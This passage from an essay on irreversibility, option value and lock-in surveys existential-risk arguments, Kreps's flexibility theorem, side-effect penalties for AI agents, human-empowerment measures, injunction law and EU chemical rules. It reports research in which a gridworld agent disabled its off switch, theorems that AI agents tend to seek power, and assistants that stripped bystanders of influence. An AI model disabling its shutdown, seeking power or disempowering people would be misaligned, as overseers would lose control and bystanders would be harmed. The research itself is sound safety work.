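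In the paper's example, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction by bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all later times. If survival without this government would be worth 100, the lower extinction risk adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the less valuable civilisation adds 95 − 100 = −5. The government would make the future worse by 4, but someone following maxipok would choose it.

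The government would be worthwhile if the risk of extinction without it were above 5%, or if people could get rid of it soon enough. If value were spread evenly over time and the government lasted for only a thousandth of the future, the loss would be 0.005 instead of 5. So this example depends on the government being permanent as well as bad.

The paper considers three arguments for Dichotomy. One is that any society good enough to survive and keep its sense of right and wrong will gradually approach the best possible future. Like the option-value argument, this one relies on the idea that survivors will find and correct their mistakes. The paper's objection is that a dictator might learn what is valuable and not care, or might avoid hearing arguments that could change their present aims.

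A second argument is that value has an upper limit. A society of a hundred billion free and happy people already sounds nearly as good as any future could be. If it is, many futures would come close to the limit and differ little in value. But according to the paper, it is implausible that badness has a limit too, since a future full of suffering seems much worse if it is ten times larger. Terrible futures could then differ greatly in value, and making them less terrible could matter a great deal.

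The remaining argument is that the best uses of resources might be more than a thousand times as valuable as almost any other use, so every future that missed them would be close to worthless by comparison. Almost all possible arrangements of matter have no value, but this is little evidence about which arrangements people are likely to choose. Similarly, almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, but manufacturers make cars because they aim to. The paper leaves open how much better the best uses are.

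Even if they are that much better, different groups may control different shares of the resources. Suppose the best future is worth 100, and the groups who would use resources best control 30% of them, while everyone else produces almost nothing of value. The future is then worth about 30, which is neither near-best nor near-worthless. If survival is almost certain, raising the good groups' share by one percentage point adds about 1, whereas reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds only about 0.3. This comparison ignores how hard each change would be to make, which could easily reverse the priority.

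The paper also argues that we should be uncertain about Dichotomy itself. Averaging a forecast in which all futures are near-best or near-worthless with one in which their value varies continuously gives a forecast that includes many futures in between. The exception is when the best futures would be far more valuable if Dichotomy were true, because that case would then dominate the average. The paper objects that this reasoning gives too much weight to whichever theory implies the most value.

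Bostrom recognised that the concept of existential risk would be less useful if there were a wide range of plausible futures that varied continuously in value. The disagreement is therefore about which futures are likely. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes a good case that nobody has established Dichotomy, though it doesn't show how much any particular action would improve the future.

### Some commitments are worth locking in

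If futures vary in this way, we should be concerned about many lock-ins that fall short of catastrophe. The simplest advice would be to prevent them all, at least until we know more. *The long reflection as the great stagnation*, a critique of MacAskill's version of the idea, describes the long reflection as a period in which humanity avoids making any irreversible decisions. Nobody could follow this literally, since every act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, and it is hard to see how humanity could follow it even for the decisions that matter most.

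Hanson objects that humanity would have to reduce the risk of extinction greatly and then somehow stop irreversible change for a very long time. *Long reflection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference guide, explains why these aims conflict. Nearly eliminating existential risk would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, settling space and enhancing human minds, but people were supposed to reflect before making those decisions. A world authority powerful enough to forbid irreversible change might also be impossible to remove.

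Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* applies the same point to human enhancement. Supporters of the long reflection sometimes expect people with enhanced minds to agree on the best future. But whether to enhance people is one of the main questions the reflection is meant to answer. If enhancement is a mistake, humanity may have ruled out the best future before the reflection begins.

*For A Deep Reflection* defends the more modest idea of delaying decisions of cosmic significance until we have better decision-makers. It expects superintelligent AI to improve our ability to reflect, given how much AI systems have improved since 2023. This version avoids part of Hanson's complaint because it allows irreversible decisions about smaller matters. However, *Beyond Existential Risk* lists the values and goals of the first human-level AGI systems among things that might have permanent effects.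 People therefore have to make at least one dangerous decision, about those values and goals, before AI can give them better advice.

Preventing every lock-in would also prevent people from locking in something good. Bostrom describes futures in which humanity uses mature technology well at first but cannot keep doing so, because rival factions waste resources or compete destructively. Humanity's last chance to establish lasting coordination may come while it is developing that technology. If people refuse to commit to coordination to keep their options open, they may lose those options later. Ord's state of lasting safety would itself be a kind of lock-in, because it is meant to keep the risk low.

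Suppose that a society can either lock in a decent constitution that would achieve 80% of the value of the best possible future, or keep reflecting until it finds the best constitution. While it reflects, there is a 1% chance each century that it will fall into a permanent and worthless state. If we ignore the value of the reflection period itself, reflecting for n centuries achieves 0.99ⁿ of the best future's value on average. This is more than 80% only if the reflection takes less than about 22 centuries.

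If the risk is 0.1% per century, it is worthwhile for the society to reflect for up to about 22,000 years. Reflecting for a million years is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 0.002% per century. Both figures rest on the assumption that reflection is certain to find the best constitution, which favours waiting.

They also assume that the society knows how good its constitution is. If the constitution would achieve only 30% of the best future, the society should be willing to reflect for up to 120 centuries at the 1% risk. A society that overestimates its constitution will stop reflecting too early and be unable to correct the mistake. Like the person facing Bostrom's genie, it has to decide when its judgement is good enough.

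*Beyond Existential Risk* recommends avoiding bad lock-ins and improving any that occur. Some of its proposals would keep options open for longer, such as a temporary ban on acquiring territory in space, or clauses under which major treaties lapse unless governments renew them. (Pausing AI development would have a similar effect.) Others would make a lock-in less harmful if it happened, for example by preventing any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI. This advice is more practical than a ban on irreversible decisions, but people can follow it only if they have some idea of which values and institutions are better.

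### Humanity is not one decision-maker

A river authority that puts off flooding a valley expects to make the later decision itself. Models of waiting likewise assume that the later decision-maker has the same aims as the present one, so the value of learning cannot be negative. This result does not hold when one generation leaves a decision to another, because their aims may differ. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that giving future people more options can be bad if their values or judgement are worse than ours.

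For example, suppose we could settle some question permanently and get a result worth 50. Leaving it to our descendants would produce a result worth 100 by our standards if they share our considered values and 0 if they do not. We should leave it to them only if there is more than a 50% chance that they share those values. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, similarly judges the option value of preventing extinction to be neither clearly positive nor large.

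One commenter on the Forum post argues that the option-value argument works best when the person making it will also make the later choice, and that humanity as a whole is a very different agent from that person. Humans might reflect carefully and still accept enormous suffering for the sake of other goals, or endorse harsh retribution. The commenter compares them to a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and pauses to consider whether to make them green or blue, which would not reassure anyone who did not want paperclips.

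It is also unclear who "humanity" includes. Bostrom defines it as intelligent life originating on Earth, because he sees no reason to believe that membership of our biological species is what matters. He adds that permanently preventing humans from changing their nature could itself be an existential catastrophe. So whoever eventually holds the option might not be human in the ordinary sense, and we know even less about what they would do with it.

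In a 2019 talk, Ord discussed adopting the perspective of humanity, as if the species were a single agent thinking about its whole life. This can help us see what is at stake, but not who will act. A decision not to settle space holds only if every group able to settle it refrains. If there were 100 such groups and each had an independent 99% chance of refraining, the chance that all of them did would be only 37%. Brauner and Grosse-Holz regard this as a particular difficulty for a civilisation without a central authority.

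Many of the beings affected might have no part in the decision. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider futures in which powerful agents create large numbers of animals or conscious digital minds to use as tools. The agents could live well and see no need to change course, even if most of the beings in their civilisation were suffering.

The people who pay to preserve the option also don't receive most of the benefit. Bostrom describes the reduction of existential risk as a global public good. A country that reduces the risk bears the cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, so countries tend to do too little. Even a world government would capture only the part of the benefit that goes to people alive at the time. Later generations might gladly pay us to take more care, but they have no way to do so.

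## How lost options are measured when values are unknown

To calculate quasi-option value, we have to know the probability and value of each outcome. A river authority that cannot value a dry valley can still list what people could no longer do if it flooded the valley. Economists have worked out when people who don't know what they will later want should mind losing a choice. Researchers who study artificial agents have turned lost choices into a score a computer can calculate.

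### Preference for flexibility

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers a person who picks a set of options now and will choose one option from it later. We can call the set a menu. Kreps assumes that the person's ranking of menus meets three conditions:

- The person can compare any two menus and never ranks them in a circle.
- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu that it contains.
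- If adding some options to a menu does not improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains it does not help either.

The last condition assumes that the person will take only one of the options. For example, the key to a mountain hut is worthless without the hut, so the menu should combine them into a single option, "stay in the hut".

Kreps proves that such a person ranks menus as if they were unsure of their future tastes. We can write the value of a menu M as

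V(M) = Σ p(s) × (the highest u(a, s) of any option a in M),

where s is a possible future taste, p(s) is its probability, and u(a, s) is how much a person with that taste would value option a. In other words, a menu is worth the expected value of its best member, which the person will pick once they know what they want.

Suppose the authority is equally likely to end up caring mainly about water or mainly about wilderness. If it cares about water, a dam is worth 10 and a park is worth 4. If it cares about wilderness, the dam is worth nothing and the park is worth 8. A menu with only the dam is worth 5 and one with only the park is worth 6, but a menu with both is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 8 = 9. Removing an option can never raise a menu's value, because the best remaining option was already on the menu.

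This shows that losing an option is never good, but not how bad it is. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that representations like Kreps's cannot separate tastes from beliefs. The authority would rank the menus the same way if it thought it had only a 25% chance of coming to care about wilderness, but would then care twice as much, and would care correspondingly less about water in the other case. So putting a number on a lost option requires getting the probabilities from somewhere else.

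*Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework* (Nehring 1999) extends the approach to actions whose effect on the menu is uncertain. Its main axiom is a preference for "more opportunities in expectation", so an action that only might close off the valley can also count as a loss.

The condition that a larger menu is never worse rules out some ordinary preferences. Someone giving up alcohol may prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve it, and someone faced with two hundred pension plans may choose badly. The theorem also assumes that one person picks the menu and later chooses from it.

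### What an agent can still reach

The designer of an artificial agent needs to put a number on lost options. Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room and there is a vase in its way. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalise an agent for making parts of its environment harder to reach, rather than listing everything the robot should leave alone.

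In their work, a state is a complete description of the environment, including the agent's position. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ under any course of action,

where N is the number of steps that the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of zero. If γ is 1, delay does not matter, and R is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get to y. This is undiscounted reachability.

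We can now compare the current state, s, with a baseline state, b, in several ways:

Unreachability = 1 − R(s; b)

Relative reachability = the average, over all states y, of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Attainable utility = the average, over a set of goals g, of |V_g(b) − V_g(s)|

Here V_g(x) is the most an agent starting from x could achieve by pursuing goal g. Alex Turner and two co-authors introduced the attainable utility measure in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019).

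Unreachability depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. Relative reachability adds up the agent's lost ability to reach each possible state, and attainable utility does the same for goals that may be more complicated than reaching a state. Attainable utility also counts gains, because it uses the absolute difference.

These measures supply the probabilities that Kreps's theorem does not specify. Suppose that for each state there is one possible taste that values reaching only that state, and that all these tastes are equally likely. The value of a menu is then the share of states that the person can still reach. If nothing happens by chance and an action only removes options, undiscounted relative reachability equals the fall in this share.

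The agent receives its reward for the task minus β times the measure, where β sets how much side effects matter. If β is 10, the agent loses 5 points for an irreversible change that scores 0.5. It will walk around a vase if the detour reduces its reward by 1 point, but it will still break eggs to make an omelette worth 20 points. A strict ban on irreversible actions would prevent it from making the omelette.

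### Counting broken vases

Krakovna and colleagues use the example of a room with two vases that the agent can break but not mend. The room has four states: both vases intact, only the left broken, only the right broken, or both broken. From the state with both intact, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks the left vase, it can reach only two, so it has lost half of them. After it breaks both, it can reach only one.

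The same method works for three vases, which have eight states. All scores below use undiscounted reachability and compare the room with its original condition.

| Vases in the room | Vases broken | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 of 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 of 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 |
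| 3 | 3 | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.875 |

Unreachability gives the maximum score as soon as one vase is broken, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to spare the others. The relative reachability score keeps rising, but each breakage adds half as much as the one before. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking one scores 0.5 and breaking the other ninety-nine adds less than 0.5. After ten breakages, breaking all the remaining vases adds less than 0.001.

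Few vase owners would agree with this. The scores come from counting combinations of vases, and each breakage halves the number that remain. If we instead use attainable utility with one goal per vase, achieved if that vase is intact later, the score is 1/3 after the first breakage, 2/3 after the second and 1 after the third. If the only goal is to have some vase to put flowers in, the score stays at 0 until the last vase breaks, then rises to 1. All these patterns are consistent with Kreps's conditions, so the conditions do not determine how quickly losses should add up.

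### What to compare the result with

The score also depends on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues use gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares, to show that each obvious baseline can reward bad behaviour.

One natural baseline is the *starting state*. In the sushi gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the sushi. But nobody can restore the sushi once it is eaten, so an agent penalised for every departure from the starting state takes it off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour "interference".

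The *inaction* baseline compares the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. This solves the sushi problem, because the person would have eaten the dish anyway. However, it leads to a problem called offsetting in the vase gridworld, where the agent's task is to take a vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. The agent removes the vase, collects its reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

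The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. It penalises the agent only once for rescuing the vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. But when an agent puts a vase on a belt, the vase breaks only later, and by then it would break even if the agent did nothing. Comparing only the immediate states therefore misses the damage, so the designer has to project both states forward and compare the futures.

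Doing nothing may be disastrous. If an agent is driving on a winding road, the default outcome of doing nothing is always a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee.

The box gridworld tests the measure of change rather than the baseline. The agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing it into a corner leaves it stuck forever, while pushing it to the right takes slightly longer but leaves it movable. Neither push allows an exact return to the starting state, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Unreachability is therefore 1 in both cases, so the agent takes the shorter path. Relative reachability penalizes the corner more, because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else.

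The table shows whether the trained agents behaved as the designers wanted.

| Measure | Baseline | Sushi | Vase on belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Inaction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | Inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
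| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Attainable utility gave the same results as relative reachability with the starting state and stepwise inaction baselines. Undiscounted relative reachability avoided offsetting because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so carried no penalty to offset. Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting state baseline only because the agent could not get back to the starting state whatever it did, so its penalty was always at the maximum.

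An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test. These tests therefore mainly show which penalties introduce new faults. Only the box test, where that agent scored zero, shows a penalty preventing damage.

Krakovna and colleagues also chose β separately for each penalty and each gridworld, taking the value that produced the best behaviour by the designers' standard. So they had to know which outcomes were bad before they could set the penalty. The results show that a suitable β exists, but not that someone who couldn't recognise harm would find it.

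### Future tasks

The early measures were plausible, but their formulas were somewhat ad hoc. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar measure from the simple assumption that side effects matter because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it.

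They imagine that the agent will receive one unknown task after the current one. Each possible task is to reach a particular state, and all are equally likely. While working on its current task, the agent receives an extra reward in proportion to

Σ F(i) × E[γ^Nᵢ],

where F(i) is the probability of task i and Nᵢ is the number of steps that the agent would need to complete it. Rewarding an agent for being able to return to its starting state is the special case in which this is the only possible future task.

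This reward alone leads to interference, because future tasks might involve the sushi and the agent gains by keeping it away from the person. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that starts from the state the baseline would have led to. The real agent gets credit for a task only when both have completed it, so the larger of their two step counts determines the reward.

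For example, suppose that γ is 0.9 and a task would take three steps by default but five after the agent's actions. The agent gets 0.9⁵ = 0.59 for this task instead of 0.9³ = 0.73, and the difference of 0.14 is the task's contribution to relative reachability. If the agent had instead made the task easier than it would have been by default, it would get no bonus. When nothing happens by chance, the future-task reward gives the same incentives as relative reachability, and Krakovna and colleagues prove that this reward never encourages interference. They do not extend the proof to environments with chance events.

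They also changed their minds about the baseline. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized when it opens the door. From then on, the broken vase is the default, so the agent has no reason to close the door behind it. If the result is instead compared with doing nothing from the beginning, the agent has a reason to close the door.

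When the agent closes the door or puts the rescued vase back on the belt, it undoes a consequence of its own action. We want it to close the door but not to put the vase back, because saving the vase was the purpose of the belt task, while letting in the wind was only a side effect of going to the shop. A baseline cannot distinguish these cases without some information about what the task is for. The 2020 experiments did not include the belt task, so they do not show whether offsetting would return.

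The experiments used the sushi and box gridworlds, a room with a vase in the agent's path, and puzzles in which boxes block the way to coins. Each coin disappears when the agent collects it, so some irreversible change is unavoidable. The table shows the average number of interferences per attempt for sushi and side effects per attempt for the rest.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase in path | Box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
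|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Returning to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks with baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Preserving the agent's ability to return to the start worked only where the task required nothing irreversible. Preserving its ability to complete future tasks worked better, and the designers needed less knowledge of harm to set β, since they used the highest value that still let the agent do its job. But the exact calculation ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes, and when a neural network estimated the result instead, the agent still caused about one side effect per attempt.

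Other work suggests that we may not need to consider many goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, reports that preserving attainable utility leads to cautious but effective behaviour even when the goals are random. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used just one random goal in large worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules determine which cells on a grid live or die. Their agents completed their tasks and avoided many side effects. This is probably because very different goals depend on some of the same things. If so, the method will be weakest at protecting things that few goals depend on, which may include a rare plant.

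### Are all states equally important?

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so the score depends on how finely we describe each part of the world. Choosing that level of detail can still involve a judgement about value.

Suppose that engineers can hold a reservoir at any of 99 water levels, and we describe the dry valley as a single state. The river authority can reach all 100 states before flooding the valley and only 99 afterward, so flooding removes 1 of 100 states and scores 0.01. If we instead distinguish 9,900 ways in which people could plant and manage the dry valley, flooding removes 9,900 of 9,999 states and scores 0.99, even though the valley and the dam are the same.

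An authority that has not surveyed the plants does not know which distinctions it has left out. Its ignorance about the valley can therefore affect the score, even though it does not have to put a value on anything.

Krakovna and colleagues recognise that we often care much more about being able to reach some states than others. They suggest giving each state a weight, which the agent could learn from human feedback. In 2020 they similarly suggested learning the distribution of future tasks. Suppose there are two vases, an heirloom and a cheap one. We might give a weight of 0.45 to each of the two states in which the heirloom is intact and 0.05 to each of the two in which it is broken. Breaking the heirloom then scores 0.9 and breaking the cheap vase scores 0.5, whereas with equal weights both score 0.5.

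Weighting the options improves the measure, but it requires the judgement about value that a proxy for harm was supposed to replace. That judgement might be easier here, since we would only need to know roughly which kinds of options matter.

Discounting also involves a judgement. If γ is below 1, an action that only makes a state slower to reach counts as a partial loss. But the measure ignores what else the agent would have to give up to reach that state, and Krakovna and colleagues note that this can be a great deal even when the state is one step away.

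### Whose options count?

The measures above describe what the agent can reach, which may differ from what other people can reach. If the river authority fences off the valley and keeps the key, it can still reach every state it could reach before. Relative reachability is therefore zero, although everyone else has lost access to the valley.

An agent may also protect its own options at other people's expense. Turner and four co-authors studied this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which defines the power of a state as the average value an agent could attain from it across many possible goals. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as showing that most reward functions favour keeping more choices available. An agent with almost any goal would do better with money, freedom of movement and the ability to keep running. *The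 Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the theorems show only what is typical across goals, not that every goal has this effect.

Many of these options can belong to only one party. If an agent occupies the only doorway, other people cannot use it. An off switch is an even clearer case, because if people use their option to stop the agent, the agent loses all of its own options.

Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent in a gridworld where it could disable its off switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the relative reachability or attainable utility measure penalised only losses of options. Staying switched on gave the agent more options than the baseline did, and gains carried no penalty. Penalising gains as well as losses prevented this, but it also discourages an agent from making useful changes.

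Yang and colleagues measured how much an assistant that helps one person affects someone else nearby. They generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's influence over the near future or to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. Then they calculated how strongly the bystander's actions affected the state three steps later, and compared this with the bystander's influence when the assistant acted at random.

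The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. The rate was highest with assistants that inferred goals and could also freeze the bystander for three steps. It was lowest with assistants that had the same abilities but were trained to increase the user's influence. In some layouts, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal itself. These figures measure how often the bystander lost influence in small artificial worlds, but they don't measure how serious the loss was.

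Yang and colleagues argue that reachability would miss some of these losses. A state may remain reachable even though the bystander's own actions no longer have much effect on whether it comes about. For example, a visitor may be able to enter the valley only when the authority chooses to open the gate.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the combined influence of the user and the bystander. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new objective increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user achieved considerably less. The new objective weighted the two people equally, and Yang and colleagues say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

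### Measuring other people's options

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) criticise reachability and attainable utility for taking the agent's perspective. They propose measuring what people can achieve instead. This develops an idea from *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which defines human power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals.

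For each person h and each possible goal g, let C be the probability that the person would attain the goal if they wanted to, discounted for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

I_h = log₂ Σ C²,

where the sum runs over all possible goals. Someone who can attain any of four goals for certain has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If each attempt would succeed only half the time, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1 and the person has zero bits, the same as someone with a single certain goal. (The exponent can be any number above 1, but Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is a natural choice.)

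They then combine everyone's power into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI_h),

where the sum runs over people, and a higher ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. Suppose that ξ is 1 and that the authority's manager and a visitor each have one bit, because each can be inside the valley or outside it. P is then zero. If the manager locks the gate, the visitor's power falls to zero bits and P falls to −0.58. Giving the manager more options can never fully make up for this, however many there are.

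The measure also departs from Kreps's condition that a larger menu is never worse, because people make more mistakes when they have more options. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, someone who would choose correctly between two options 88% of the time has the most power with about six options. With six, they get the one they want about 60% of the time.

To measure the options of the people affected, we need much more than a model of what the agent can do. Heitzig and Potham's method requires a model of the world, a model of how people behave given their goals, and a set of goals that people might have. It doesn't require knowing anyone's actual goals, but somebody still has to decide who counts as a person and how much inequality of power to tolerate.

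Their measure also treats all goals alike, so it depends on how many goals people can attain and how reliably, but not on which goals. If a dam replaces walks in a wild valley with sailing on a lake, a person who could do one and can now do the other has as much power as before. Krakovna and colleagues objected similarly to penalising reductions in an agent's overall control of its environment, because the agent could destroy one option and create another without penalty. We can avoid this by comparing each person's ability to attain each goal with and without the action, and counting only the losses. This would apply relative reachability to people instead of to the agent.

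Heitzig and Potham analyse only simple cases and leave testing to a later paper. In those cases, the system usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. They also warn that the system might give people false beliefs about one another if doing so helped them coordinate. Another risk they identify is that a convenient but inaccurate model of people could lead to wishful thinking. For example, a system that overestimates how easily visitors could get through a locked gate would underestimate the harm of locking it.

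## When irreversibility is a good guide to harm

We can count the options an action removes without knowing whether losing them will make anyone worse off. To use irreversibility as a proxy for harm, we also need a reason to expect permanent effects to do more damage than temporary ones, and the simplest is that permanent effects last longer.

### Temporary and permanent damage

Suppose that a harmful action does damage D each year. If people can undo it, they suffer the damage for the T years it takes them to notice, then pay a repair cost K. If they cannot undo it, the damage continues forever, and we divide it by the discount rate r to get its present value:

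loss from a temporary harm = D × T + K

loss from a permanent harm = D/r

Suppose a harm does 1 unit of damage a year, the discount rate is 3%, people notice the harm after one year, and repair costs 2 units. The total loss is 3 units if the harm can be repaired and about 33 if it is permanent. The permanent loss is about 11 times as large, although both harms do the same damage in the first year.

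Suppose that a regulator receives 100 proposals, half with permanent effects and half with temporary ones, and that 10% of each half are harmful. The regulator cannot tell which ones are harmful, so it blocks every proposal with permanent effects. It stops five harmful proposals and 45 harmless ones, and lets five harmful ones through. Blocking 50 proposals at random would produce the same number of errors on average. But the harmful proposals the regulator stopped would have caused losses of 167 in total, and those it let through cause losses of only 15, so it avoids about 92% of the losses.

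In this example, knowing that an action is irreversible does not help predict whether it is harmful. Irreversibility is still a useful proxy because mistakes about irreversible actions would have the worst consequences.

The advantage depends on the numbers, as the table shows. (For long periods we also have to discount the temporary loss, which makes it D × (1 − e^(−rT))/r + K × e^(−rT).)

| Change to the example | Temporary harm | Permanent harm |
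|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 33 |
| Discount rate is 7% | 3 | 14 |
| People take 30 years to notice the temporary harm | 21 | 33 |
| "Permanent" damage fades by 7% a year | 3 | 10 |
| Temporary harm does damage of 40 a year | 41 | 33 |

The last row shows why the yearly damages need to be of similar size, though not equal. The temporary harm is worse only if it does more than about 30 times as much damage each year, but a regulator who knows nothing about the size of either harm cannot rule that out.

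Repair also has to cost less than the damage it would undo. If it cost 40, people would do better to live with damage worth 33, and the harm would last as long as an irreversible one even though engineers could reverse it.

So far, the regulator has blocked proposals outright. If it only delays them while researchers investigate, Bernanke's condition for waiting applies, with the loss taken from the duration model. A year's delay is worthwhile if

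p × q × L > cost of the delay,

where p is the probability that the action is harmful, q is the probability that a year's research would reveal the harm, and L is the loss that the regulator would then avoid.

If p is 10% and q is 50%, a year's delay is worth up to 1.67 for an action with permanent effects, but only 0.15 for one with temporary effects. A delay that costs 1 is therefore worthwhile only if the effects are permanent.

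The status quo also has to be acceptable. If it does damage of 1 a year that the action would end, the loss from delay rises from 1 to 2, and the regulator should not wait even in the permanent case. If research has no chance of revealing the harm, q is zero and no delay that causes a loss is worthwhile. The regulator should still count the larger loss from a permanent harm when it decides whether to approve the action, but it gains nothing by delaying that decision.

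Finally, the regulator has to be right about which harms people can undo. If 10% of the harms it classes as temporary turn out to be permanent, the average loss from a harm in that class is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 33 = 6, twice what the regulator expected. The opposite mistake causes only unnecessary delay, so it makes sense to treat doubtful cases as permanent where delay does little harm.

### Irreparable harm in court

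Judges use a version of this proxy when one party to a lawsuit asks for a *preliminary injunction*, an order that binds the other party until the trial. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (Posner, 1986), a supplier had dropped a distributor. The distributor sued for breach of contract and obtained an order requiring the supplier to tell dealers that the distributor was still authorised. The supplier appealed.

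A judge at this stage has an incomplete record and could be wrong either way. Posner, a federal appeals judge, reasoned that the judge should minimise the expected cost of a mistake, which means granting the order if

P × Hₚ > (1 − P) × H_d.

Here P is the probability that the plaintiff is right, Hₚ is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses, and H_d is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants. Lawyers call this the Leubsdorf–Posner formula because the law professor John Leubsdorf had already proposed the same approach. Harm is *irreparable* if payment after the trial would not make up for it, so courts treat compensation as equivalent to restoration.

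Suppose the plaintiff has a 40% chance of being right, and the irreparable losses would be 100 for the plaintiff and 50 for the defendant. The judge should grant the order even though the plaintiff will probably lose at trial. But if the defendant could later compensate the plaintiff for 80 of the 100, only 20 would be irreparable, and the judge should refuse. If the plaintiff then put up a bond covering 40 of the defendant's 50, the judge should grant the order.

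| Irreparable loss to plaintiff | Irreparable loss to defendant | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of granting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 0.6 × 50 = 30 | Grant |
| 20 | 50 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 0.6 × 50 = 30 | Refuse |
| 20 | 10 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Grant |

The total losses are the same in all three rows. The judge can ignore losses that money would compensate, because the court can order payment for them after the trial, when it knows who was right.

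Courts deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction meet most of the conditions for using irreversibility as a safe proxy for harm. The injunction lasts only until a trial that should settle who is right. The formula counts the irreparable harm from refusing an injunction as well as from granting one, so it does not assume that the status quo is harmless. Lichtman's *Irreparable benefits* describes the aim as minimising irreversible judicial error, and reports that judges become more reluctant to take whichever step poses the greater irreversible threat.

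The hardest condition to meet is judging correctly which losses can be repaired. In the second row, the plaintiff's loss of 80 is compensable only if the defendant can pay when damages are due. If the chance that the defendant will be bankrupt by then is more than about 69%, the plaintiff's expected irreparable loss exceeds 75 and the judge should grant the order.

A judge using the formula must also estimate P, and so must still consider who is right. Some judges disliked the formula for other reasons. Judge Will, concurring in the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, called it "intellectually diverting", noted the criticism that it virtually abolished trial judges' customary discretion, and pointed out that the same court had since reaffirmed the traditional standards. Several US appeals courts instead ask whether the plaintiff will probably win,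 whether refusing the order would cause irreparable harm, how the harms to the two sides compare, and how the order would affect the public. These questions cover many of the same considerations as the formula, but the judge decides how much weight to give each answer.

### Chemicals that do not break down

A court can expect an answer within months or years, but chemical regulators may wait decades to learn whether a substance is harmful, and by then it may have spread around the world. European Union law therefore allows them to act on how long a substance lasts. *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, has a separate category for substances that are "very persistent and very bioaccumulative" (vPvB), which count as substances of very high concern without proof that they are toxic. By contrast, a catch-all category for other substances requires scientific evidence of probable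 serious effects.

A substance is very persistent if its half-life, the time that half of it takes to break down, is longer than

- 60 days in marine, fresh or estuarine water, or
- 180 days in the sediment beneath such water, or
- 180 days in soil.

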